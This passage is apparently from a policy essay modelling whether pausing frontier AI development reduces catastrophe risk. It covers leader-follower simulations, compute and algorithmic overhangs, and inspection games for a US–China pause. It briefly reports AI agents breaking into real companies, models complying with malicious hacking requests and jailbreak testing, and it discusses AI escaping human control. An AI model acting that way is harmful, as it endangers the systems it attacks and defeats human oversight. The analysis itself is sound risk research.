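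Gan also simulates how the risk of catastrophe changes when one country slows down and another does not. The leader is the lab from the earlier model, with its 18-month schedule and 75 percent risk at full speed. The follower starts six months behind, never slows down, and gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Either country can cause the catastrophe.

The first two columns of numbers assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI. The last column assumes that the other country also finishes.

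| What the leader does | Risk if danger ends with the first to finish | Of which from the follower | Risk if both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and only serves customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a cap | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
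| Does its research with older models (a lag) | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into capabilities and 25% into safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Races, but moves 20% of computing power from customers to safety | 57% | 16 points | 99% |

The pause with safety research does best in the first column because it comes early. The follower catches up during the year-long pause, but only to the leader's starting point, where the monthly danger is still small. The leader then resumes with four times as many chips, having done a year of intensive safety research. The follower has nothing more to copy until the leader pulls ahead again.

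A pause spent only serving customers removes much less risk. It still helps a little, partly because, in the model, some safety learning needs no dedicated computing power.

Ignoring the follower, the cap cuts the leader's own risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the lag cuts it to 68 percent. Both do harm when the follower is racing, because they slow the leader mostly near the end. The leader spends the extra time holding almost finished AI while the follower copies it. The follower's own research also speeds up as its models improve, by as much as ten times over the whole range. Under the cap, the time the follower needs to catch up falls as low as 1.5 months. Soon there are two extremely dangerous systems instead of one, and the follower's developers know less about making theirs safe.

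The risk of losing the lead is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's risk cap if China keeps racing. It matters less for Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which is much shorter than the 21-month lag in the simulation. Setting fixed shares of computing power works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

All of these percentages depend on the scenario's very high starting risk, a guess about how productive safety research is, and the speed of development. If the leader needs 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the risk is 87 percent with racing and 49 percent even with the best pause. That pause starts around month 15, so a pause can also come too early.

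### Whether the first to finish ends the danger

The advantage of pausing almost disappears in the last column. If both countries race and both finish, the risk is 99 percent, and the year of safety research lowers it only to 94 percent. The leader's own AI is safer, but the follower still goes through every dangerous stage with little safety knowledge.

The first column therefore depends on what Gan calls a "defensive intervention," in which the winner protects the world from the other country's AI. The winner might disable the rival's data centers or build defenses strong enough to contain whatever the rival creates. Gan assumes this outcome without arguing that it is likely.

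Safety research that reaches the follower would help even without such an intervention. If the follower's own safety work were as productive as the leader's normal work, the risk after the leader's pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent. If the follower kept its weaker program but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. So a leader that doubts it could neutralize a rival's AI has a strong reason to share its safety methods.

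How much a change of leader matters also depends on whether the winner can end its rival's AI program. A country strong enough to do that can also dominate its rival, so whoever finishes first controls what happens next. If no winner can do that, finishing second is less disastrous, but a unilateral pause also achieves much less. It is inconsistent to expect an American victory to end the danger from Chinese AI but a Chinese victory to leave the United States free to continue its own program.

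A leader that is overtaken can also still finish first. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stands still for 36 months and the follower passes it. The leader then restarts with 64 times its original computing power and finishes first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody left to copy, and its own research is slow. Losing the lead in this case matters only if the follower does something decisive while it is ahead. A follower with stronger research of its own might stay ahead.

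### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

In September, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing," which Bauschard criticizes as vague. In terms of the sum, Amodei is claiming that n, the chance of a catastrophe if the rival leads, is higher than m.

Most of the evidence for it concerns misuse. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing working exploits, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. Kimi K3 also attempted offensive hacking despite its safeguards. The developers of both models publish the weights, so users can remove any safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars. The committee also describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker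 reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

The record is mixed, however. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a known jailbreak. It also answered fewer dangerous biology questions than other Chinese models and was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. DeepSeek's model had complied with almost every malicious request in a similar test a year earlier, so at least one Chinese company now seems to do better.

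Weak safeguards against misuse don't show that a company would ignore signs of misalignment. The best-known cases of AI agents breaking into real companies involved American models. That does not prove American developers are more careless, because their models are more capable and they disclosed the incidents themselves. Open release does matter for misalignment, because nobody can recall a published model after discovering it is dangerous.

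Chan says China's policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and schools, and are not trying to build AGI. If so, China might not rush toward superintelligence just because the United States had paused. But DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI, and the Chinese government could change its priorities if China took the lead.

If one developer stops because its models seem dangerous and another overtakes it, the new leader is one that did not stop. That makes some increase in n plausible, whatever the rival's nationality. The main example's assumption that the rival is 1.5 times as dangerous is therefore reasonable, but no measurement supports the exact number.

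### Whether an authoritarian lead would last

A Chinese lead would do limited harm if the next American model ended it, but the fear is that it would be permanent. If Anthropic is right that AI would free dictators from depending on people to enforce their rule, one of the main ways dictatorships fall would disappear. Amodei adds that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. The AI Futures Project has written that if AI progress in the next few years determines the future, small differences in enforcing chip controls could decide whether the US or China dominates totally.

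Bauschard replies that "leading in AI" can mean many things. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots and more AI in its factories. Bauschard would judge a lead by what it lets one side do to the other, whether countermeasures could defeat it, and whether it would survive the next model release. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon.

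The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei claims it would be bad if China lost control of its AI and also bad if China kept control and used it against others. But, as the sum showed, the more likely China is to lose control, the less the risk of deliberate misuse matters.

Gan's model suggests that whether a country can regain a lost lead depends on when it loses it. If China got six months ahead but the United States still had five times the computing power, American research would be √5, or about 2.2, times as fast at equal capability. The United States would close the gap by roughly 1.2 months each month and catch up in about five months.

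A head start matters more near the end of the period. With the same computing power, research is about 3.2 times as fast with the final model as with the model from the halfway point, even though only three months separate them at full speed. That speedup is larger than the 2.2 times from the extra chips. A country three months behind at that stage would keep falling further behind unless it could copy the leader. So a country that loses the lead through an early pause may be able to regain it, but it may not be able to if the loss comes just before AI reaches top human level.

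This calculation assumes that the leader does not attack. China could use a temporary advantage to hack American data centers or seize Taiwan, where manufacturers make almost all advanced chips. An American lead could also provoke such an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before their advantage became permanent. If that danger is real, doing everything possible to protect the lead is risky too.

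No AI-equipped dictatorship has existed, so nobody can say with confidence how long one would last. The chance that it would last affects a, the share of value lost if the rival wins and keeps control of its AI. Suppose lasting Chinese domination would destroy 80 percent of the future's value and a temporary Chinese lead would destroy almost none. Then a is 0.8 if a lost lead is certain to be permanent, and 0.2 if it has a one-in-four chance of being permanent. In the main example with m at 20 percent, the break-even q is about 7 percent in the first case and 17 percent in the second.

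## How large a compute overhang becomes and whether it adds danger

In the main example, a compute overhang adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a misalignment catastrophe. That number combines an estimate of how much unused computing capacity builds up during the pause with an estimate of how much more dangerous it is to make the same progress quickly afterward. If faster progress is no more dangerous, even a huge overhang adds no risk.

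### How the argument has changed since 2023

The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have stopped labs from training stronger models, but chipmakers would have kept improving their chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

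When progress is gradual, developers can use a well-tested model to help check a slightly stronger one. If a government lifted the pause all at once, as Belrose feared, the new model may be too far ahead of the old one for that to work. Cheaper chips would also weaken the pause while it lasted, because existing models do better when they can try many answers and compare them.

Bostrom adds that algorithms may accumulate as well as chips, and that people would miss the chance to get used to weaker AI first. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, where no government could control it. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project similarly warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

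An overhang does not normally bring dangerous AI sooner than if there had been no pause. If chips and algorithms improve at their usual rate during the pause, a developer can at most return to the old trend afterward. The overhang is a problem because it cancels part of the delay and compresses the remaining progress into less time.

### How much capacity builds up

The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If a company's stock of chips grows at that rate during a pause, its computing power doubles after six months, quadruples after a year and reaches 16 times its starting level after two years.

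In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a lab restarts after a one-year pause at only double its old speed. Its advantage then shrinks, because a lab that never paused would also have more chips by the later stages. When the lab reaches the final AI model, it is moving only about 35 percent faster than it would have been at that point without a pause. Even so, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final AI model by only 5.2 months.

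The size of the overhang depends a lot on whether the company keeps buying chips. The first row below comes from Gan's paper. The other two apply its equations to a company that buys fewer chips during the pause, then returns to its old rate of growth.

| Computing power during a 12-month pause | Amount at the end, relative to the start | Research speed at the restart | Delay to the final model |
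|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 4 times | 2 times | 5.2 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 8.4 months |
| Does not grow | The same | The same | 12 months |

Companies might well buy fewer chips if they could not train new models. But a short pause would probably change little, because companies order chips and build data centers far in advance, and they could still use the chips to serve customers.

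During a slowdown, a company can keep its chips busy by serving customers, but it can later return them to research. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a slowdown cuts capabilities research's share of computing power from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. If the company reversed this overnight, capabilities research would have more than three times as much computing power without any new chips. If research speed scales with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the research would go about 1.8 times as fast.

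The company would have to turn away many paying customers to do that, which is a reason to expect a slower return. But those customers' payments would have helped it buy more chips in the meantime, so the overhang may also be larger.

### Algorithms can pile up too

Algorithmic progress may be a larger part of the overhang than chips. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. The number of chips in a company's data centers is therefore a poor guide to how strong its next model will be.

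Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which would let a developer match the previous year's performance with about a sixth of the computing power. The table combines this estimate with the growth in chips.

| What continues during a one-year pause | Effective computing power for training at the end |
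|---|---|
| Neither chips nor algorithms | The same |
| Chips only | 4 times |
| Algorithms only | 6 times |
| Chips, and algorithms at half their usual rate | about 10 times |
| Both at their usual rate | 24 times |

A rule that bans only large training runs could leave a company near the bottom of the table. A full pause, which also stops research into better algorithms, would leave it near the second row, but is harder to enforce because researchers can have ideas without using chips.

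But they need chips to test those ideas, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Small-scale tests may also be misleading. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25.

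Researchers limited to small experiments during a pause would overlook some good ideas, which would make the overhang smaller. But some ideas that looked minor during the pause might prove powerful when large training runs resumed. A regulator who relied on small tests could then underestimate how much the first new model would improve on earlier ones.

### When speed adds danger

Let v be the speed of progress, in units of capability per month, and suppose the hazard per month is

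c × v^b

where c sets the overall level of danger and b measures how steeply the danger rises with speed. A developer crosses a capability range of size F in F/v months. Multiplying the monthly hazard by the number of months gives the cumulative hazard:

(F / v) × c × v^b = c × F × v^(b−1)

The table shows what happens to the cumulative hazard when the developer covers the same range faster.

| b | At twice the speed | At four times the speed |
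|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 times | 0.25 times |
| 0.5 | 0.7 times | 0.5 times |
| 1 | The same | The same |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 4 times |

The row for b = 0 describes state hazard, and the row for b = 1 describes step hazard. An overhang adds danger only if b is above 1 for at least part of the hazard. At b = 2, doubling the speed raises a cumulative hazard of 0.2 to 0.4 and the probability of catastrophe from 18 to 33 percent.

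*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an earlier draft of the working paper Gan draws on, derives the same condition for technology in general. It compares developing new technologies to running a series of risky experiments. If each experiment carries the same risk regardless of how many others are under way, b is 1. The condition applies to continuing progress. If all the danger comes from progress, stopping for good is always the safest choice.

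They also find that a good government response can make faster progress safe at values of b above 1. In their model, a government weighs consumption against safety and gives up more consumption when faster progress raises the danger. Once it has started making such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

b < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces the risk, and γ, which is above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If both are 2, the limit on b rises from 1 to 3.

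The paper warns that this result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases helps protect against accidents at every biology lab in a city, but each lab needs its own protective equipment. AI safety involves both kinds of measure. A reliable way to detect deception could protect against every model it works on, but a team that needs two months to evaluate one model cannot evaluate two in that time.

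A more recent version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high." This is weak evidence about an overhang. The earlier draft considers technologies that advance together and notes that speeding up a dangerous one without the ones that protect against it can raise the risk. After a pause, AI capabilities might advance twice as fast as before while evaluators and lawmakers worked no faster.

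Nobody has measured b for AI, though it is probably above 1 if developers in a hurry test less. But a doubling of speed is not unusual by recent standards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment that found capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

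If the estimate is right, ordinary competition has already caused about as much acceleration as the end of a one-year pause would in Gan's model. Anyone who opposes a pause because b is high has the same reason to worry about the present pace, although a restart would add further acceleration.

### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Gan also examines a pause in which safety research achieves nothing, which isolates the effect of growing computing power. The scenario is the same as before, with danger split equally between state hazard and step hazard.

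A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the world spends an extra year with the first model. The resulting compute overhang gives the lab more chips, so it spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models, which lowers the hazard by 0.201. Overall, the pause in this case reduces the hazard by 0.173 and the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points.

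A pause's effect on risk depends on when it begins. The saving changes little with the start date, but waiting becomes more dangerous as the lab's current model becomes more capable. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, an immediate pause lowers the risk by 2.3 points, and a pause can start as late as month 30 and still be useful.

It also depends on later models being much more dangerous than early ones. If every model carried the same state hazard, a pause without learning would always add danger, because the final model would still arrive 5.2 months late and the world would be exposed to that hazard for longer.

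The next table uses Gan's scenario, but with step hazard rising more steeply with speed. It also shows the same calculation for a 20 percent starting risk. In the last row, the lab limits itself to its original pace after the pause.

| After a 12-month pause at the start, with no safety learning | Change in risk if m = 75% | Change in risk if m = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast restart, b = 1 | −4.7 points | −2.3 points |
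| Fast restart, b = 1.5 | −1.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Fast restart, b = 2 | +2.7 points | +1.5 points |
| Fast restart, b = 3 | +10.2 points | +6.5 points |
| Restart at the original pace, any b | +0.7 points | +0.4 points |

The fast restart becomes harmful when b passes about 1.6. The threshold is that far above 1 because the faster lab also spends less time with dangerous models, which partly offsets the danger of hurrying.

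We can use these numbers to roughly check o, the danger that the overhang adds in the earlier sum. At m = 20 percent and b = 2, a fast restart is about 1.1 points more dangerous than a restart at the original pace, close to the 1 point in the main example. At b = 1, o would be about −0.03. At b = 3, it would be about 0.06, which would cancel the whole benefit of the pause if the other inputs of the main example stayed the same. The disagreement about o is therefore mostly about b, and there is very little evidence to settle it.

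### Restarting gradually

A developer can repeat its original schedule a year late, like the lab in Gan's learn-first policy, instead of using all of its new capacity at once. It then moves at its old speed, so the value of b no longer matters.

A gradual restart looks better when safety research is productive. If it is as productive as Gan estimates from the AI Futures Project's guesses, a year-long pause with safety research leaves a 15 percent risk if the lab then keeps to its original pace, and 20 percent if it returns to its usual research share. The second pause also starts six weeks later, but the risks differ mainly because a slower lab has more time to learn between models.

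The government could also use Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research to restart after a pause, by raising the cap in small steps. Larsen and Dean think auditors could measure the share going to capabilities research to within about 6 percent, even if companies tried to deceive them.

However, a cap on the share gets weaker as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power quadruples in a year, 15 percent of the new total is almost as much as 64 percent of the old one. To hold the pace steady, a government would have to keep lowering the cap or limit total computing power. Gan notes that a company under such a cap could even buy extra chips to regain its old speed.

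Neither kind of cap deals with algorithms that improved during the pause, but a limit on capability would. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. Companies would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. If used after a pause, the limits would stop a company from crossing several at once, whether its advantage came from chips or algorithms.

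Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could make a model much more capable at that stage without getting closer to the limit.

A gradual restart also puts a country or company that paused alone at a disadvantage. In Gan's scenario, a fast restart delays the final model by 5.2 months, while a restart at the original pace delays it by the full 12. If a rival has spent the pause catching up, the extra chips are the leader's best way to get ahead again. Holding them back lowers o but raises q, the added chance of losing the lead. Rivals that paused together could avoid this by restarting together, but as their stock of chips grew, each would be more tempted to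 break the agreement early.

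## Whether a pause agreed between rivals can hold

If the United States and China pause together, neither gains on the other while both comply. The chance of losing the lead, q, is then the chance that the rival cheats and either nobody notices in time or nobody responds.

In the main example with m at 20 percent, a pause is worthwhile if q is below 10 percent. Suppose a secret program succeeds two times out of three. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival cheats is below about 15 percent. The limit is about 1.5 percent when m is 5 percent, and nearly 50 percent when m is 60 percent. (These limits ignore the harm from the race that would resume if the rival cheated and failed.)

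An agreement also makes a longer pause possible. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, barely lower than the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. But a lone leader has to restart after 12 months or fall behind. A mutual pause of 24 months leaves a 7 percent risk, and one of 36 months leaves 2.3 percent. For these figures, Gan assumes that the first country to finish its AI ends the danger from the other's. If both countries go on to finish, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

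### What would keep two governments honest

Gan also asks whether two self-interested governments would sign such an agreement and keep it. Each can pause or secretly advance. Survival is worth 1 to a country and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Chance of avoiding catastrophe × value − cost | A country's payoff |
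|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Inspections help because a country that discovers a secret program can restart its own, which returns both countries to the ordinary race. The threat to restart is believable because restarting is worth 1.0 to the cheated country, while waiting is worth only 0.6.

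If inspectors have a probability p of finding a secret program in time, cheating has an expected value of 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), while complying is worth 2.5. Complying is therefore the better choice when p is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

Inspectors find a secret program "in time" if they find it before the cheater draws level. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to do that. If inspectors find a secret program at a steady rate of k per month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−kw). A 32 percent chance within 12 months requires a k of about 0.032, so a secret program would run for an average of 31 months before inspectors found it.

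Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating and 1.0 from racing, so it will accept inspections that reduce its payoff by up to 1.5. Gan sets that reduction at 27 × k for each country, which makes the highest k they would accept about 0.056. At the start they need a k of only 0.032, which reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, still better than racing.

Such weak inspections are enough only because they make cheating not worth the risk. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would require a k of 0.19, more than three times what either country would accept. The agreement could therefore break down if one government overestimates its ability to hide a program, or values control much more than its rival thinks.

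### Why time runs out

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, while the gap in capability stays the same. The later the trailing country starts cheating, the more computing power it has and the faster it closes the gap. Inspectors then have less time to find its secret program, so they have to look harder.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Inspections needed (k) | Payoff after paying for them |
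|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspections strong enough to deter cheating would leave both countries worse off than racing. The limit comes in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the price of inspections. At half the price, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before it ends. At double the price, the agreement never starts. The date also depends on how quickly countries react. If a country needs two months to restart after discovering cheating, cooperation ends in month 10.9.

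If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the date is also month 10.9. In this model, the catch-up time shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement that froze both countries' stocks of chips would stop it from shrinking. In practice, better algorithms could still shorten it.

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, about three times as long as a pause can hold in Gan's main example. To hold that long, it would need much cheaper inspections, limits on chips, or a larger gain from cooperating.

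### Rivals of nearly equal strength

The follower in Gan's main example does little research of its own. A stronger follower would catch up sooner, leaving less time to detect any cheating. In the next table, the follower is always six months behind.

| Speed of the follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
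| 0.13 (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 6.0 | never |
| 1.00 (equal computing power) | 4.4 | never |

The rough estimate above, based on chip counts, put China's catch-up time at seven to nine months. At Gan's price for inspections, an agreement would last about eight months if the catch-up time starts at nine months, but less than one month if it starts at seven. If inspections cost half as much, an agreement would work with a catch-up time of only 3.4 months, so one could start even between countries with equal computing power.

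If the two countries also have equally capable AI, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately, and inspections can help only if a small lead is not decisive. If a country needs a 12-month lead to dominate the other, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If a nine-month lead is enough, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if six months is enough, cooperation never starts. This is a problem for Plan A, which deliberately lets China catch up before the pause.

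Keeping China behind can also make cooperation end sooner. If the leader would get 60 percent of the control in a contested race and the same share under the agreement, the follower has less to lose by cheating, and cooperation ends in month 2.9 instead of 18.9. Chip controls could therefore help or hurt. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, but a follower that expects to end up with little control has more reason to risk cheating.

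### Matched safety research and invented numbers

An agreement can also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk remaining after a 36-month mutual pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk that the game assigns to cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement still lasts longer than it would without the requirement, unless the added checks raise the price of inspections by more than 27 percent.

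None of these dates is a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The costs, the game's chances of catastrophe, the equal shares of control and the price of inspections are also invented, as is the assumption that a cheating leader always needs 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. If growing computing power shortens that time as well as the follower's catch-up time, the main example ends in month 12.4. The shrinking catch-up time is better founded, since it requires only a growing stock of chips.

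The results also change if the governments in the game believe the simulation's own risk figures. A race then carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so a country that discovers cheating does better to keep waiting than to restart its own development. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of inspection deters the cheater. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk from a race falls enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

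Governments that are less worried about the risk have the opposite problem. If development at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the threat works from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little to them that the agreement fails almost immediately. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts until month 5.3.

People who think a race would almost certainly kill everyone have the strongest reason to want an agreement, but they cannot credibly threaten to race if a rival breaks it. They would need to threaten something else, such as sanctions or the sabotage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider.

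Cheating may also be less rewarding than it looks in the game, where a leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes it. In the simulation described earlier, a leader that stood still for 36 months still finished first. If finishing first is what counts, the follower in the main example gains nothing decisive by cheating.

The game shows only that cooperation is possible. Racing remains stable even when an agreement could hold, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too.

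### Why other models disagree

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. Suppose an AI costs 1 to deploy and has an even chance of being safe or causing a catastrophe. If it is safe, the first player to deploy gains 10. If it isn't, each player loses 50. The first to deploy can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 − 1 = −21, and the other player can expect −0.5 × 50 = −25. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but a player who expects the other to deploy does better by going first, because −21 is better than −25. The paper calls this the "suicide region."

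The expected loss of 25 falls on both players, so it cancels out when either compares going first with going second. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change that comparison. A player who thinks its rival is less careful has more reason to hurry. If the rival's AI had only a 40 percent chance of being safe, the advantage of going first would rise from 4 to 9.

In this model, players deploy sooner than society would want unless the first to deploy an unsafe AI owes a penalty of twice the harm the catastrophe does to one player, or the loser gets a large share of the prize. In the example, a penalty of 100 or a share of about 49 percent would make a player wait until the AI was worth 102, instead of deploying as soon as it was worth 2. According to the paper, however, nobody could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe.

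The losses cancel because the model compares only deploying first with deploying second. It assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives both countries the option to pause. In its model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, so a country can make itself safer by pausing.

In that model, mutual restraint is stable if both governments think losing control of AI would be bad enough, compared with what they would gain by winning. That threshold is lower when the winner's advantage is smaller, and can also be lower when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. If the countries are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, only racing is stable. Between these cases, the outcome may depend on whether the governments trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower races.

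Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing, and cite expert statements and opinion polls. In one 2023 poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But the model depends on what governments believe, and Trump has compared such warnings to hoaxes.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers companies that care only about their own profits, though it suggests its results might apply to the United States and China. Danger begins when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research. Suppose safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and each unit of progress a company makes raises its own profits by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1.

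Profits grow by 1 per unit of time if both companies race and by 0.5 if both keep pace with safety research. Racing therefore adds 0.5, so pacing can last only if the hazard of racing is at least 0.5. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of 1, half its own rate of 2. Once the hazard is above 1, slowing down for a while is better for the company even if its rival never does, and racing is no longer stable. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last.

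Companies can also hide new models until they release them. In the middle range, pacing survives only if rivals find out soon enough, and the less companies fear a catastrophe, the sooner that has to be. With the paper's discount rate and a constant hazard, lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the longest tolerable delay by about 85 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, which would help rivals find out sooner, at least among American companies.

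Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their race model, published in AI and Society in 2016, each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. If nobody knows how capable any team is, every team takes full precautions as long as the range of possible capabilities is at least the enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If everyone knows, the leading team takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

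In a model of an AI race between two teams, with an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 1, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either team's capability, including its own, and 42 percent when both teams know both. The risk is higher in the second case because a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

Inspections would reveal this kind of information. But the teams in this model choose their precautions once and cannot punish a rival for what they learn. In the models where transparency helps, the players respond to what they discover. So an agreement that provides for inspections should also specify what happens when inspectors find something. Even then, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that inspections could set off a final sprint if they show a country that its rival is about to finish.

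### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks so far have not dealt with any of this in detail. At the White House on September 24, 2026, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The US and Chinese governments promised a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still used "AI."

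A pause agreement would have to define the systems it covers. Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but they did not go into a definition, BigGo Finance reported.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

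A channel for incidents could help a country respond after it discovered a violation, or keep an accident from being mistaken for one. It would not help anyone find a secret program, and neither country has promised to stop any activity that inspectors could check for.

Enemies have agreed to inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals under agreements with detailed verification. A US assessment of the START treaty on strategic weapons separated three tasks: gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered, and responding in time. For AI, under Plan A, the two rivals would declare their computing power and train models only in data centers that inspectors had audited.

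Rival countries have never tried an agreed pause on frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues identify the lack of ways to verify AI agreements as a practical obstacle to a moratorium. The employees who signed the July letter asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI, so they evidently did not think the existing ones were good enough.

A secret program might also be too small for auditors to detect. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research needs only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power, while Larsen and Dean expect auditors to have a 6 percent margin of error.

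Inspections could also create a security problem. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country to its enemies. An inspector who can tell what a data center is training may learn how to copy the model or attack the building. Gan counts only the resources that inspections use, so their real burden could be greater and the agreement could end sooner.
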